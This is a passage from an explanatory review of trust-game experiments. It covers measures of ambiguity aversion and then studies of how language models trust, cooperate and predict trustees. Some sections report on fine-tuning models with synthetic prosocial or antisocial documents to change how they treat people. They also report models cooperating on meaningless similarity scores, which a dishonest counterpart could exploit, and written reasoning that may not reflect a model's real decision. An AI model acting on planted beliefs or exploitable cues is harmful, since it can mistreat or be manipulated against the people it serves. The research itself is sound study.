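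After deciding whether to trust, each participant chose between pairs of bets. For example, she could choose between winning €15 if her partner shared and winning €15 with a known chance of 50%. If she preferred to bet on her partner, the known chance rose to 74% in the next question, and if not, it fell to 26%. After four questions, the researchers knew her matching probability for sharing to within about three percentage points. They repeated this for the partner's other two options and for the three pairs of options, such as "share or middle", which made 24 questions.

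Both bets in each question offer the same prize, so a general dislike of gambling lowers the value of both and doesn't affect the comparison. To discourage strategic answers, the experimenters had each participant start by drawing a sealed envelope containing the one decision that would determine her payment.

The researchers remove the effect of beliefs by averaging the answers. Someone who treats unknown odds like known ones has matching probabilities equal to her beliefs. Her probabilities for the three single options must add up to 1, so they average 1/3. Each option appears in two of the three pairs, so her probabilities for the pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3. These averages are the same whether she is optimistic or pessimistic. For example, beliefs of 60%, 30% and 10% give pairs of 90%, 70% and 40%, which average 2/3.

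Any departure from these averages reflects the person's attitude to ambiguity. The method uses two indices:

*b* = 1 − (mean for pairs + mean for single options)

*a* = 3 × [1/3 − (mean for pairs − mean for single options)]

The index *b* measures ambiguity aversion. It is zero for someone who treats unknown odds like known ones, positive for someone who prefers known odds, and negative for someone who prefers unknown odds. The index *a* measures *insensitivity*, a failure to distinguish enough between likely and unlikely events. A person with *a* = 1 values a bet on two of the trustee's options no more than a bet on one, as if every uncertain event had a fifty-fifty chance.

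Suppose a trustor has these matching probabilities:

| The bet pays if the trustee chooses | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| Share | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.20 |
| Keep | 0.20 |
| Share or middle | 0.65 |
| Share or keep | 0.65 |
| Middle or keep | 0.35 |

The mean is 0.30 for single options and 0.55 for pairs, so:

*b* = 1 − (0.55 + 0.30) = 0.15

*a* = 3 × [1/3 − (0.55 − 0.30)] = 0.25

The index *b* measures ambiguity aversion, as the missing 10 points did in the urn example. This trustor values a bet on sharing like a 50% chance and a bet against sharing like a 35% chance. One of the two bets must win, so the values should add up to 100%. Hers add up to 85%, and the missing 15 points are her ambiguity aversion. The index *a* measures how much of the normal response to likelihood is lost. Adding a second option to a bet should raise its value by about 33 points on average, but for her it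 adds only 25, so she has lost a quarter of the normal response.

Under some further assumptions, the same answers reveal what she believes. The formula in Li and colleagues' paper simplifies to this, where *m* is the matching probability of an option and *n* that of the other two together:

belief = 1/2 + (*m* − *n*)/[2(1 − *a*)]

For sharing, this gives 0.5 + (0.50 − 0.35)/1.5 = 0.60. The other two options are 0.20 each. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the trustee will share, but values a bet on it as if the chance were 50%. Treating the 50% as her belief would mistake part of her caution for pessimism about the trustee.

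The indices can also distinguish the two trustors in the earlier example who both refuse. The one who dislikes being poorer than the trustee has *b* = 0 and *a* = 0, because her dislike doesn't depend on how uncertain the odds are. The one who puts extra weight on the worst outcome has *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5.

### Do these attitudes affect trust?

Li and colleagues recruited 182 participants at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. They dropped 20 who at least twice valued a single option more than a pair that included it, which makes no sense if the prize is the same. Of all the trustors, 54% chose to trust. Among trustees, 22% shared, 25% took the middle option, and 53% kept the most they could.

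The researchers had predicted ambiguity aversion, but participants showed none on average. The mean of *b* was −0.01 and the median was zero. Individual values ranged widely, from −0.78 to 0.58, and participants with higher values trusted less. A trustor whose aversion was one standard deviation higher was about 8 percentage points less likely to trust, after the researchers accounted for beliefs and insensitivity.

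Beliefs had a larger effect. For a trustor with no insensitivity, beliefs one standard deviation more optimistic raised the chance of trusting by 26 percentage points. The same change raised it by 22 points at the median insensitivity of 0.16 and by 15 points at 0.34. An insensitive trustor may be well informed about a trustee and still make little use of the information.

These are correlations between people's answers, so they don't prove that ambiguity aversion causes distrust. Still, the finding helps explain why attitudes to ordinary lotteries, which have known odds, often don't predict trust.

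The experiment also partly supports Fehr's advice to ask people directly how trustworthy they think others are. Participants with more optimistic beliefs scored higher on standard survey questions about whether most people can be trusted, and ambiguity attitudes were not significantly related to the scores. But beliefs and ambiguity attitudes together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, so a survey is a poor guide to what any one person believes about a particular trustee.

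### Betrayal or ambiguity?

Li and colleagues (2020) argue that Bohnet and Zeckhauser's gap may have nothing to do with betrayal. Bohnet and colleagues had claimed that a dislike of unknown odds should not affect a minimum acceptable probability. They reasoned that a trustor can consider the possible shares of honest trustees one at a time, asking whether she would trust if the share were 24%, then 25%, and so on. Each question involves known odds, so her cut-off would depend only on how she feels about known odds.

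Li and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfectly consistent decision-maker, but doubt that people think this way. A trustor states her minimum before she learns the share, so she may look at the whole situation at once and ask how likely she is to end up with 15, 10 or 8 points. A higher minimum makes the sure 10 points more likely, so someone who dislikes unknown odds can protect herself by raising her minimum. How far she raises it depends on her beliefs about trustees, which the method was supposed to make irrelevant.

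In their numerical example, nobody minds betrayal, and the trustor would accept a gamble with known odds if it had at least a 24.5% chance of winning. In the trust game, she thinks there is an even chance that 29% of trustees are honest, and otherwise considers every share equally likely. In the risky dictator game, she considers every possible number in the envelope equally likely. If she treats unknown odds like known ones, the minimum chance of winning she requires is 25% in both games. If she is about as insensitive as people typically are to known probabilities, it is 40% in the trust game and 31% in the risky dictator game. If she is strongly averse to ambiguity, it is 73% in the trust game and 39% in the risky dictator game.

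The example shows that a gap can arise without betrayal aversion. It is less clear whether this happened in the original experiments, because the example assumes that the trustor expects worse odds from people (about 40% on average) than from the envelope (about 50%). Bohnet and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that participants would suspect the experimenters of putting a low number in the envelope. Neither of their papers reports what participants expected.

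Li and colleagues then tested for betrayal aversion with their own method. They assigned 248 Erasmus students to bet on one of three things:

- which letter was on a card drawn from a deck of four, where the students didn't know how many cards had each letter
- which of three snacks a fellow student would choose for themselves
- which of the three options a fellow student would choose as trustee in the trust game

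Only the last involves a possible betrayal. The researchers used the snack bets to measure *social ambiguity*, their term for uncertainty about what other people will choose even when the choice isn't part of a game.

| What students bet on | Mean aversion (*b*) | Mean insensitivity (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Snacks | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Trustees | −0.05 | 0.28 |

Students disliked unknown odds only when betting on cards. They were significantly less averse to betting on trustees than on cards, and their aversion didn't differ significantly between trustees and snack choices. Li and colleagues conclude that people treat uncertainty about others differently from uncertainty about cards, and that the chance of betrayal adds no further aversion. They suggest that students felt they knew something about how fellow students behave. Insensitivity was higher for trustees than for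 cards or snacks. People seem to find a trustee's conduct harder to judge, but no more unpleasant to bet on.

However, the lower aversion to unknown odds from people makes the original gap harder to explain. Participants in the risky dictator game also faced unknown odds, set by an envelope instead of a deck of cards. If people dislike unknown odds from such devices more than from other people, they should have demanded better odds in the risky dictator game, but they accepted worse ones. Li and colleagues' explanation of the gap therefore requires more pessimistic beliefs about people, the greater insensitivity towards trustees, or both.

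The bets may also have been a poor way to detect betrayal aversion. A student could bet that a trustee would keep the money, and would then profit from the trustee's selfishness. If she lost a bet on sharing, it was not because the trustee had exploited her trust in that bet. Since *b* averages over bets on honest and selfish conduct, a strong dislike of being cheated might barely change it. The 80 students who bet on trustees were also in the 2018 paper's sample, so the two papers are not independent evidence about trustees. Li and colleagues say they make no strong empirical claims at this stage.

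Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether ambiguity explains betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found no betrayal aversion when participants knew the odds, according to Li and colleagues. Houser, Schunk and Winter likewise found no difference between decisions by people and random decisions by a computer. If the gap disappears once the odds are known, ambiguity probably plays some part in it. But *What you don't know won't hurt you* held the probability of betrayal fixed and still found that trustors invested less when they could learn of a betrayal. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain this, since hiding the result gives the trustor no information about how honest trustees are.

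The gap is probably real, rather than a result of participants misunderstanding a complicated question. In 2016, Quercia repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, used frequencies instead of probabilities, and worked out the minimum from a list of choices. Participants understood the task better, but the findings were similar. Betrayal aversion and ambiguity probably both contribute to the gap, though nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

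### If the trustor feels no betrayal

The two accounts make different predictions about a trustor that can't resent being cheated, as may be the case for an AI agent. In Bohnet and colleagues' formula, such a trustor has *c* = 0, so its minimum acceptable probability is the same whether the outcome depends on a person's choice or a marble draw. But an agent without feelings can still treat unknown odds differently from known ones, so ambiguity could make it cautious towards strangers.

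The purchasing agent needed a reliability of about 83% before using a translation unchecked was cheaper than checking it. Suppose it demands 90% from a translator with no record. If the cause is ambiguity aversion, it should also demand more than 83% from a translation program that never cheats but fails at random at an unknown rate. Once it learns the odds, its demand should fall back to 83%, whether the errors come from bad luck or bad faith. The whole-situation reasoning that Li and colleagues describe could also make the agent demand more from strangers than from programs if it expects strangers to be less reliable, even though it minds betrayal no more than a random fault.

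Another test is to hide whether the counterpart cheated. An agent that feels no betrayal should rely on a counterpart just as readily when it will never find out. This applies only if they meet once, because in repeated dealings even this agent would prefer to find out so that it can decide whether to rely on the same counterpart again.

Neither account predicts that an unfeeling agent would demand better odds to trust a person than to bet on a marble draw when the payoffs are the same and it knows the odds of both. A language model might do so anyway, because it learned from human writing in which people resent betrayal more than bad luck. Such a gap would therefore show that the model chooses as a betrayal-averse person would, but not that it feels betrayed.

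## How do language models play the trust game?

Language models usually send some money in the trust game, but much of the evidence comes from experiments in which the model plays a human character. These experiments mostly tested whether models could stand in for people in social science. How a purchasing agent would treat another company's translator is a different question, because the purchasing agent isn't playing a character.

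In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early and detailed set of trust game experiments. They tested GPT-4, several older OpenAI models, Meta's Llama 2 models, and the small open Vicuna models. Developers have since replaced all these models, but later studies borrowed the experimental design.

### Playing a human character

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, home, job and background. One was a police officer in Los Angeles and another was a chef in Miami. They gave a model one character's description and the rules of the game, and had it write out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. In some variants, they told the model to forget that it was an AI and act as a human.

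Most models sent positive amounts for most characters. Vicuna-7b sent the most and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 the least. The researchers compared GPT-4 with people in earlier experiments:

| Measure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent in the trust game | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Average sent in the dictator game | $3.60 | $6.30 |
| Share relying on a person with a 46% chance of a good outcome | 54% | 72% |
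| Share taking a gamble with the same chance | 29% | 21% |

Most of the $6.90 that GPT-4 sent in the trust game looks like generosity rather than trust. Cox's method estimates trust by subtracting what a player gives in the dictator game, where the recipient can't send anything back. By this method, trust accounts for only 60 cents of the amount GPT-4 sent, or about 9%, compared with 39% for people. The 60-cent difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 on a one-sided test). These results give reason to doubt Xie and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 closely matches human trust behaviour.

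The wording of the dictator game may have made the difference smaller than it should be. The researchers removed the sentence about returning money from the prompt but didn't add that the other player couldn't return any, so GPT-4 may have sent money assuming that some could still come back.

The comparison between a person and a gamble has a similar problem. In both cases the trustor could keep a sure $5 or take a 46% chance of $10, which is worth $4.60 on average. Xie and colleagues take the preference for the person as a sign of human-like willingness to rely on others. But the person received $10 or $20 if the trustor relied on them and nothing otherwise, while the gamble affected nobody else. A generous character would therefore favour the person even if it trusted people no more than the gamble. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's risky dictator game avoids this problem by keeping the second player's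 payoffs the same as in the trust game. Xie and colleagues ran that game too, but used it to study how models respond to risk.

They also had pairs of characters play seven rounds together, with the same model in both roles. In 14 of GPT-4's 16 pairs, the trustee usually returned more than the trustor had sent, and the share returned stayed fairly stable. GPT-3.5 showed the first pattern in only 10 of its 16 pairs and the second in only 9. In one GPT-4 pair, the trustee kept returning half of the tripled money and the trustor raised its transfer from $7 to $8. Here one AI agent responded to another's record, but the prompts described the partner as a "person", so this isn't evidence of how GPT-4 would treat a partner identified as an AI.

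### When the model knows the odds

Xie and colleagues also adapted Bohnet and Zeckhauser's yes-or-no game. They thought models would struggle to name a minimum acceptable probability, so they told each character the probability that the trustee would share, using ten values from 0.1 to 1.0, and asked whether the character would trust the trustee.

When GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 or text-davinci-003 played the characters, more of them trusted as the probability rose. Vicuna-13b showed no similar rise. GPT-4's results were closest to those of humans.

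The break-even probability in this game is about 29%, so a trustor who cares only about average earnings should switch from refusing to trusting between 20% and 30%. One of GPT-4's characters, a police officer, refused at 10% and trusted at 90%. Both choices maximize average earnings, but almost any sensible trustor would make them, so they show little about the character's caution. The lowest probability at which each character trusted would be more informative.

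The models' results are also hard to compare directly with people's, because Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants faced ambiguity (unknown odds) while the models faced only risk (known odds). If GPT-4's answers matched people's, they might simply reproduce the caution that people show towards unknown odds, even though GPT-4's odds were known. The experiment doesn't test how GPT-4 would treat a counterpart whose reliability it had to estimate.

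### Is the written reasoning evidence of trust?

A model could send positive but random amounts, so Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in the models' reasoning. One character played by GPT-4 wrote that it strongly believed in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it had "no knowledge of the other player" and sent $5. The researchers argue that the reasoning explains the amounts, so the amounts aren't random and the models show some rationality.

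The fit between the model's written reasoning and the amounts it chose is good evidence that the amounts weren't random, but weak evidence about what caused them. The model wrote the reasoning first and then chose an amount to follow it, so we would expect them to match. The character's description may also have determined both. Like Mirsky and colleagues, Long and Teplica (2025) caution in *The AI in the Mirror* that written reasoning may not explain a model's decision.

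A stronger test would change one possible cause at a time, for example by removing the characters. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues did this in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), using the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. They ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, so the models they tested are about as old as those Xie and colleagues tested.

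Each of the three chatbots played with no character, as a selfish player, and as an unselfish player, and all three chatbots sent money in every condition. Without a character, ChatGPT-4 sent much less than the 70% median that Xie and colleagues had found with their 53 characters. It came close to 70% only when it played an unselfish person. Across the experiment, the assigned character affected play more than the choice of chatbot or the type of game did.

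Part of the generosity that Xie and colleagues found may come from how GPT-4 wrote the characters. The published examples include a "compassionate and caring" doctor, a chef with a warm personality who loves hosting dinners, and a police officer who wants to make a difference. People who sign up for an experiment are probably a more mixed group.

Ou and colleagues' method also has a weakness. In the single-round game, they had the chatbot play both sides 30 times in one request. Their 600 to 700 games per condition therefore came from only about 20 requests, and no chatbot had to rely on a separate agent.

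### Learning to trust by trial and error

An agent can also learn to trust without human writing to imitate. INFORMS (2024), an association for data and decision scientists, describes a study in which Jason Xianghua Wu and colleagues had artificial agents learn the trust game purely by trial and error. The agents developed both trust and trustworthiness, under conditions the researchers say are similar to those that let people build trust.

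INFORMS doesn't list the conditions, but the payoffs limit what they could be. If two agents meet once and nobody finds out what the trustee did, learning from earnings should lead them to the selfish outcome of sending and returning nothing. For trust to survive, a trustee that keeps the money must lose something later, which could happen if the same pair met again or future trustors could see its record.

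This result is better evidence than Xie and colleagues' that trust can arise between machines for reasons other than imitation. But its agents practised the game many times and adjusted to their earnings. A language model usually enters the game with habits from human writing and its developer's training, so it may send money to a stranger who will never be able to reward it.

### Do newer models still send money?

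Several more recent studies still aim to simulate people. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) again gives the trustor a character, to compare what role-playing agents say about trust with what they do. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) has Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash play the trust game as part of an attempt to simulate whole societies. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to studying trust between AI agents. Its games vary the offer, for instance promising up to double or up to five times the money back.

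*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gives actual amounts for two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It tests whether what a model reads about people changes how it treats them. Kumar and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic news articles, papers and forum threads about how people use AI. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit others in the second. The researchers trained separate copies of each model on each set, then had these *prosocial* and *antisocial* copies play Xie and colleagues' trust game as trustors.

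With no information about the other player's record, the original OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 of its $10. This was less than half of what people typically send and a third of what GPT-4 had sent when playing a character. The prosocial copy of OLMo sent $3.40 and the antisocial copy sent $1.10. Both trained copies of Qwen sent more than the original Qwen, even though the antisocial copy scored lower on a questionnaire about trust in people.

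The finding that models send something has held up, but GPT-4's high transfers don't seem to be typical. It is hard to tell whether newer models are more cautious, because Kumar and colleagues changed both the models and the prompts. Few published results show how much the strongest commercial models of 2026 send as trustors.

Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models are more self-interested by default. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the models played once with no further information, eight newer ones, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, defected essentially every time, while the older GPT-4o often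 cooperated. A model that defects in this game might still send money in a trust game, since the trustee can reward it.

In a separate request, Kumar and colleagues also asked each model to predict how much it would get back if it sent all $10. The antisocial OLMo predicted $13.20 and the prosocial one $12.60. By these forecasts, both would have earned more by sending everything than by keeping the $10. Yet they sent only $1.10 and $3.40 respectively, so the model with the higher forecast sent less. As with Fehr's two players, we can't infer a model's belief from the amount it sends. The small transfers could reflect extreme caution, or the models may not use their forecasts when they choose an amount.

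### Does the trustor treat people and AI agents differently?

An AI agent that trusts people might not trust other AI agents. Xie and colleagues tested this by telling the trustor that the other player was either a language model or a real person. Most of their models sent more to the person. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent 40 cents more than usual to a person and 84 cents less than usual to a language model.

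But the two descriptions differed in other ways. The researchers called the artificial player a "complicated LLM", and that wording might itself encourage caution. The trustor was also still playing a human character, so the result may show how Vicuna expects a human to treat a machine.

Kumar and colleagues described the counterpart as a person, a person who regularly uses an AI assistant, or an AI agent. The prosocial Qwen expected more money back from all three than the antisocial Qwen did. It also sent more than the antisocial Qwen to people and to users of AI assistants, but the difference was smaller for AI agents. This suggests that the distrust was mostly limited to human users, the group described in the training documents. Warning an AI agent about dishonest people might therefore do little to make it cautious when another AI agent is dishonest.

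They then showed Qwen a record of the counterpart's ten previous exchanges. In some versions, a random device decided how much to return, with the same record. These are the average amounts that the two copies sent:

| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial copy | Antisocial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
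| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial copy sent about half as much to the AI-assistant user as to the person, although both had the same generous record. It predicted that the AI-assistant user would return about $15 for every $10, almost the same as the prosocial copy's forecast. It therefore seems to have sent less for some reason other than doubt about the user's reliability.

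The exploitative records led to even larger differences. The antisocial copy sent almost nothing to a person who had returned little, but most of its money to a device that had returned just as little. Generosity can't easily explain the difference, because another participant received whatever the device didn't return. The copy may have been punishing the person, or it may have treated a device's past results as a poor guide to its next result. An agent that discounts past results in this way would be slow to stop using an unreliable tool.

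The difference between transfers to people and to devices resembles betrayal aversion, but it isn't a general feature of language models. The antisocial OLMo also sent more to the device ($3.50) than to the person ($1.50). The prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.50, so antisocial training lowered transfers to the device in OLMo, whereas it raised them in Qwen.

More evidence didn't always improve the decision. After three exploitative exchanges, both copies of Qwen sent the person nothing, but after ten, the prosocial copy sent $4.30. Calibrated trust should fall, or at least stay low, as bad evidence accumulates. Kumar and colleagues note that a transfer alone doesn't establish misplaced trust, since the copy may have sent the money out of generosity. But a purchasing agent that behaved this way would stop using a translator after a few failures, then return to it after more.

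### Does it matter if the counterpart is the same model?

Two purchasing agents from different companies may run on the same model. Long and Teplica studied whether knowing this changes cooperation in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, every player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points but the pair gains 0.6.

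Researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In half the games, they told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely told it that it was playing itself, by giving its own name as the opponent's. They also instructed some models to prioritize the common good and others to prioritize their own payoff.

The effect of the opponent's name depended on these instructions and on how the researchers presented the game. In the first study, they repeated the rules and the name every round and asked for reasoning. In the second, they reworded the instructions, didn't repeat them, and asked only for a number. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself.

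| Model | Instructions to both players | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Common good | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o | None | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Own payoff | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Common good | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Own payoff | +3.25 | +0.53 |

The large effects in the first study mostly disappeared in the second. Some of those effects may have come from the reminders. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was the seventh reminder of the rules and its opponent's name, and commented on the "competitive framing". When the models were not told to be selfish or cooperative, the opponent's name made little difference in either study.

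In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played together. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew that it was playing itself and had instructions to pursue the common good. In the two-player games, the same instructions had gone with lower contributions. Long and Teplica show that a model's name can affect cooperation, but their results don't support a general rule that models favour or distrust their own kind. Their studies had no human opponents for comparison.

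### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Kundu and colleagues described the counterpart more precisely, giving each model a similarity score from 0% to 100% for the two players instead of the counterpart's name. They then recorded how often the model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times.

To see why similarity might matter, suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then yields 2*b* + 0(1 − *b*) = 2*b* on average, while defecting yields 1 because the other player defects in either case. Cooperating is therefore better when *b* is above 50%.

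This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A player who considers only what its choice causes will defect even against an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues found both kinds of reasoning in what the models wrote.

The models' behaviour differed just as much. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

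Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, ranging from tests of moral reasoning to random coin tosses. The source made little difference in most cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when the score came from comparing random numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A dishonest counterpart could exploit this by advertising a high but meaningless score.

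None of the five games in the study was a trust game, and similarity between players would work differently in one. The trustor and the trustee make different decisions, so a trustor can't reason that sending $10 makes the trustee likely to send $10 too. It would have to ask how much it would return as the trustee. If it would return nothing, learning that the trustee thinks the same way should make it send less.

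### How much does a model expect a trustee to return?

The studies above mostly concern the trustor. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, turned to the trustee. They wanted to find each model's *prior*, which is its expectation about the share a trustee returns before it has seen any evidence. A single direct question might produce a stock answer, so they used a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it:

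1. The researchers choose a starting share, such as 80%.
2. They simulate five exchanges in which the trustor sends $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The trustee receives three times these amounts, or $75 in total, and returns each dollar with a probability of 80%.
3. They show the model the five exchanges and ask what share the trustee will return next time.
4. They use the model's answer as the new share, simulate five new exchanges, and ask again without showing the old ones.
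5. They repeat this for 30 rounds.

The model's prior slightly affects every answer, while the starting share affects only the first set of exchanges, and its effect disappears after enough rounds.

For example, suppose a model expects a return of 40%, and holds this view as firmly as if it had already seen trustees return $10 and keep $15. If it combines this with the new evidence by the standard rules of probability, its answer is:

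answer = (10 + dollars returned)/(25 + 75)

When the starting value is 80%, the trustees return about $60 of the $75, so the model answers 70%. At 70%, they return about $52.50 and the model answers 62.5%, and the next answer is about 57%. Each round moves the answer a quarter of the remaining distance to 40%. The answers settle into a stable distribution around 40% rather than a single number because the simulated returns vary by chance.

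That distribution matches the prior only if the model's answers vary as much as its beliefs do. If the model in the example always reported its average belief, its answers would centre on 40% but have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the prior. Yan and colleagues used a setting that keeps the answers varied, which may reduce this problem. The method probably measures the centre of a model's expectations more reliably than their spread.

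Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yan and colleagues tested 20 models, including members of the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Llama and Qwen families. They ran 270 chains for each model, 30 from each of nine starting shares. The answers typically stabilized within 20 rounds.

GPT-4.1's predicted returns came closest to the human distribution in Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments, where people returned 37.2% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, as if there were two types of trustee.

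### A prediction about people or a model's own conduct?

Yan and colleagues describe these distributions as the models' own trustworthiness, but in their main question they ask the model to imagine being a behavioural economist and predict what "player B" will do, not to return any money itself. GPT-4.1 might do well because its training data included the results of trust games. Accurate prediction also doesn't establish trustworthiness, since a person who correctly predicts that strangers return 37% might still return nothing.

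One experiment tested whether a model's prior helped predict how much it returned when it acted as the trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. For GPT-4.1, the typical error was 11.9 percentage points with its own prior, 12.7 with the human distribution, and 16.1 with a prior that treated every share as equally likely. GPT-4.1's returns are therefore related to its expectations, but its own prior predicted them barely better than the human distribution did. The model had also just seen how another trustee behaved, so it may have copied that example.

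The distributions seem more useful for measuring what a model would believe as a trustor. The human average of 37.2% is just above the break-even share of a third, so small differences between models' expectations could lead to opposite decisions if the models act on their forecasts. OLMo's small transfers suggest that some models don't. The expectations are also about human players, and a model may expect an AI agent to behave quite differently.

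Yan and colleagues then varied the description of the trustor. They used only GPT-4.1, which they treated as a substitute for human participants because its prior was the most human. They began with four descriptions that combined high or low warmth, meaning good intentions towards others, with high or low competence:

| Description of the trustor | Expected share returned |
|---|---|
| Low warmth, low competence | 18.4% |
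| Low warmth, high competence | 20.1% |
| High warmth, low competence | 34.5% |
| High warmth, high competence | 44.8% |

The trustor's warmth affected how much money it got back far more than its competence did. A brilliant but cold trustor who sent $10 could expect about $6 back, while a brilliant and kind one could expect more than $13.

The same pattern held for more realistic descriptions, which included a doctor, an AI and several public figures. GPT-4.1's expected returns for them ranged from 29.8% to 44.7%. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each one's warmth and competence, and these ratings explained 81% of the variation in expected returns. It rated Mahatma Gandhi's warmth at 0.95 and Elon Musk's at 0.40. The researchers' formula, which uses both ratings, predicts returns of about 43% to Gandhi and 30% to Musk.

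GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the expected returns, so the close fit shows that its stereotypes are consistent with each other, not that people or GPT-4.1 itself would return these amounts. If an AI trustee did return them, a purchasing agent could get better treatment by presenting itself as kind. To test whether one would, researchers would need to give the trustee its own payoff and tell it that the trustor is another company's AI agent.

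## Do AI agents treat unknown reliability differently from a known risk?

Language models strongly prefer known odds to unknown odds when they bet on draws from urns. It is less clear whether they also prefer a counterpart with a known record to a stranger they expect to be equally reliable, because trust games with AI trustors haven't compared the two.

### What models do with urns

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a version of Ellsberg's choice. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model picked an urn and won a prize, such as $30, if it drew a red ball. The researchers varied the prize and randomized the order of the two options.

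The models tested were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, all of which anyone can download. The Qwen and Olmo models are small by current standards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time. The version of Olmo3-7B that answers without first reasoning mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference.

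Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested larger but older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model to choose between the urns twice, once with red as the winning colour and once with black, and collected 100 pairs of answers from each. All four models chose the known urn for both colours every time.

People are less uniform, with a median of 59% of participants ambiguity-averse across 39 urn experiments. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) attributes this figure to a review by Oechssler and Roomets. But the 59% is a share of people, while the 100% is a share of one model's answers. Asking GPT-4 the same question 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than 100 people. If we count each model as one participant, Bini and colleagues found that all four were ambiguity-averse.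 Four people picked at random would all be ambiguity-averse about 12% of the time (0.59⁴), so the models may be less unusual than the percentages make them seem.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) also gave urn gambles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it measured how closely their choices followed expected utility, not their ambiguity aversion. Its statistical model assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility with some random error, so if an agent avoids an urn with unknown odds, the results can't show whether the agent dislikes unknown odds, misjudges them or chose at random.

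A limited search found no urn test on the strongest models of 2025 and 2026.

### Do these choices show ambiguity aversion?

A model might choose the known urn because it treats the winning colour as rare in the other one. Tak and colleagues describe only red as the winning colour, so their test can't rule this out. Some models also seem to favour particular colours. In a gambling task with red boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Gemini tended to choose red and DeepSeek tended to avoid it.

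Bini and colleagues' test is better in this respect because it swaps the winning colour. But they told the models to treat the two choices as completely separate, so a model could choose as if someone had filled the unknown urn with losing balls each time. To prevent this, an experimenter could say that the urn stays the same and let the model pick the winning colour.

The models may also have been repeating a textbook answer. Ellsberg's urns appear in many books and articles, which usually note that people prefer the urn whose mix of colors is known. Bini and colleagues' wording is close to the original, and the version with 25 red and 25 black balls is only slightly different.

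The order of the options might also have mattered, since Bini and colleagues always listed the known urn first. Order probably doesn't explain the whole result, because all four models consistently chose the second option in at least one other question.

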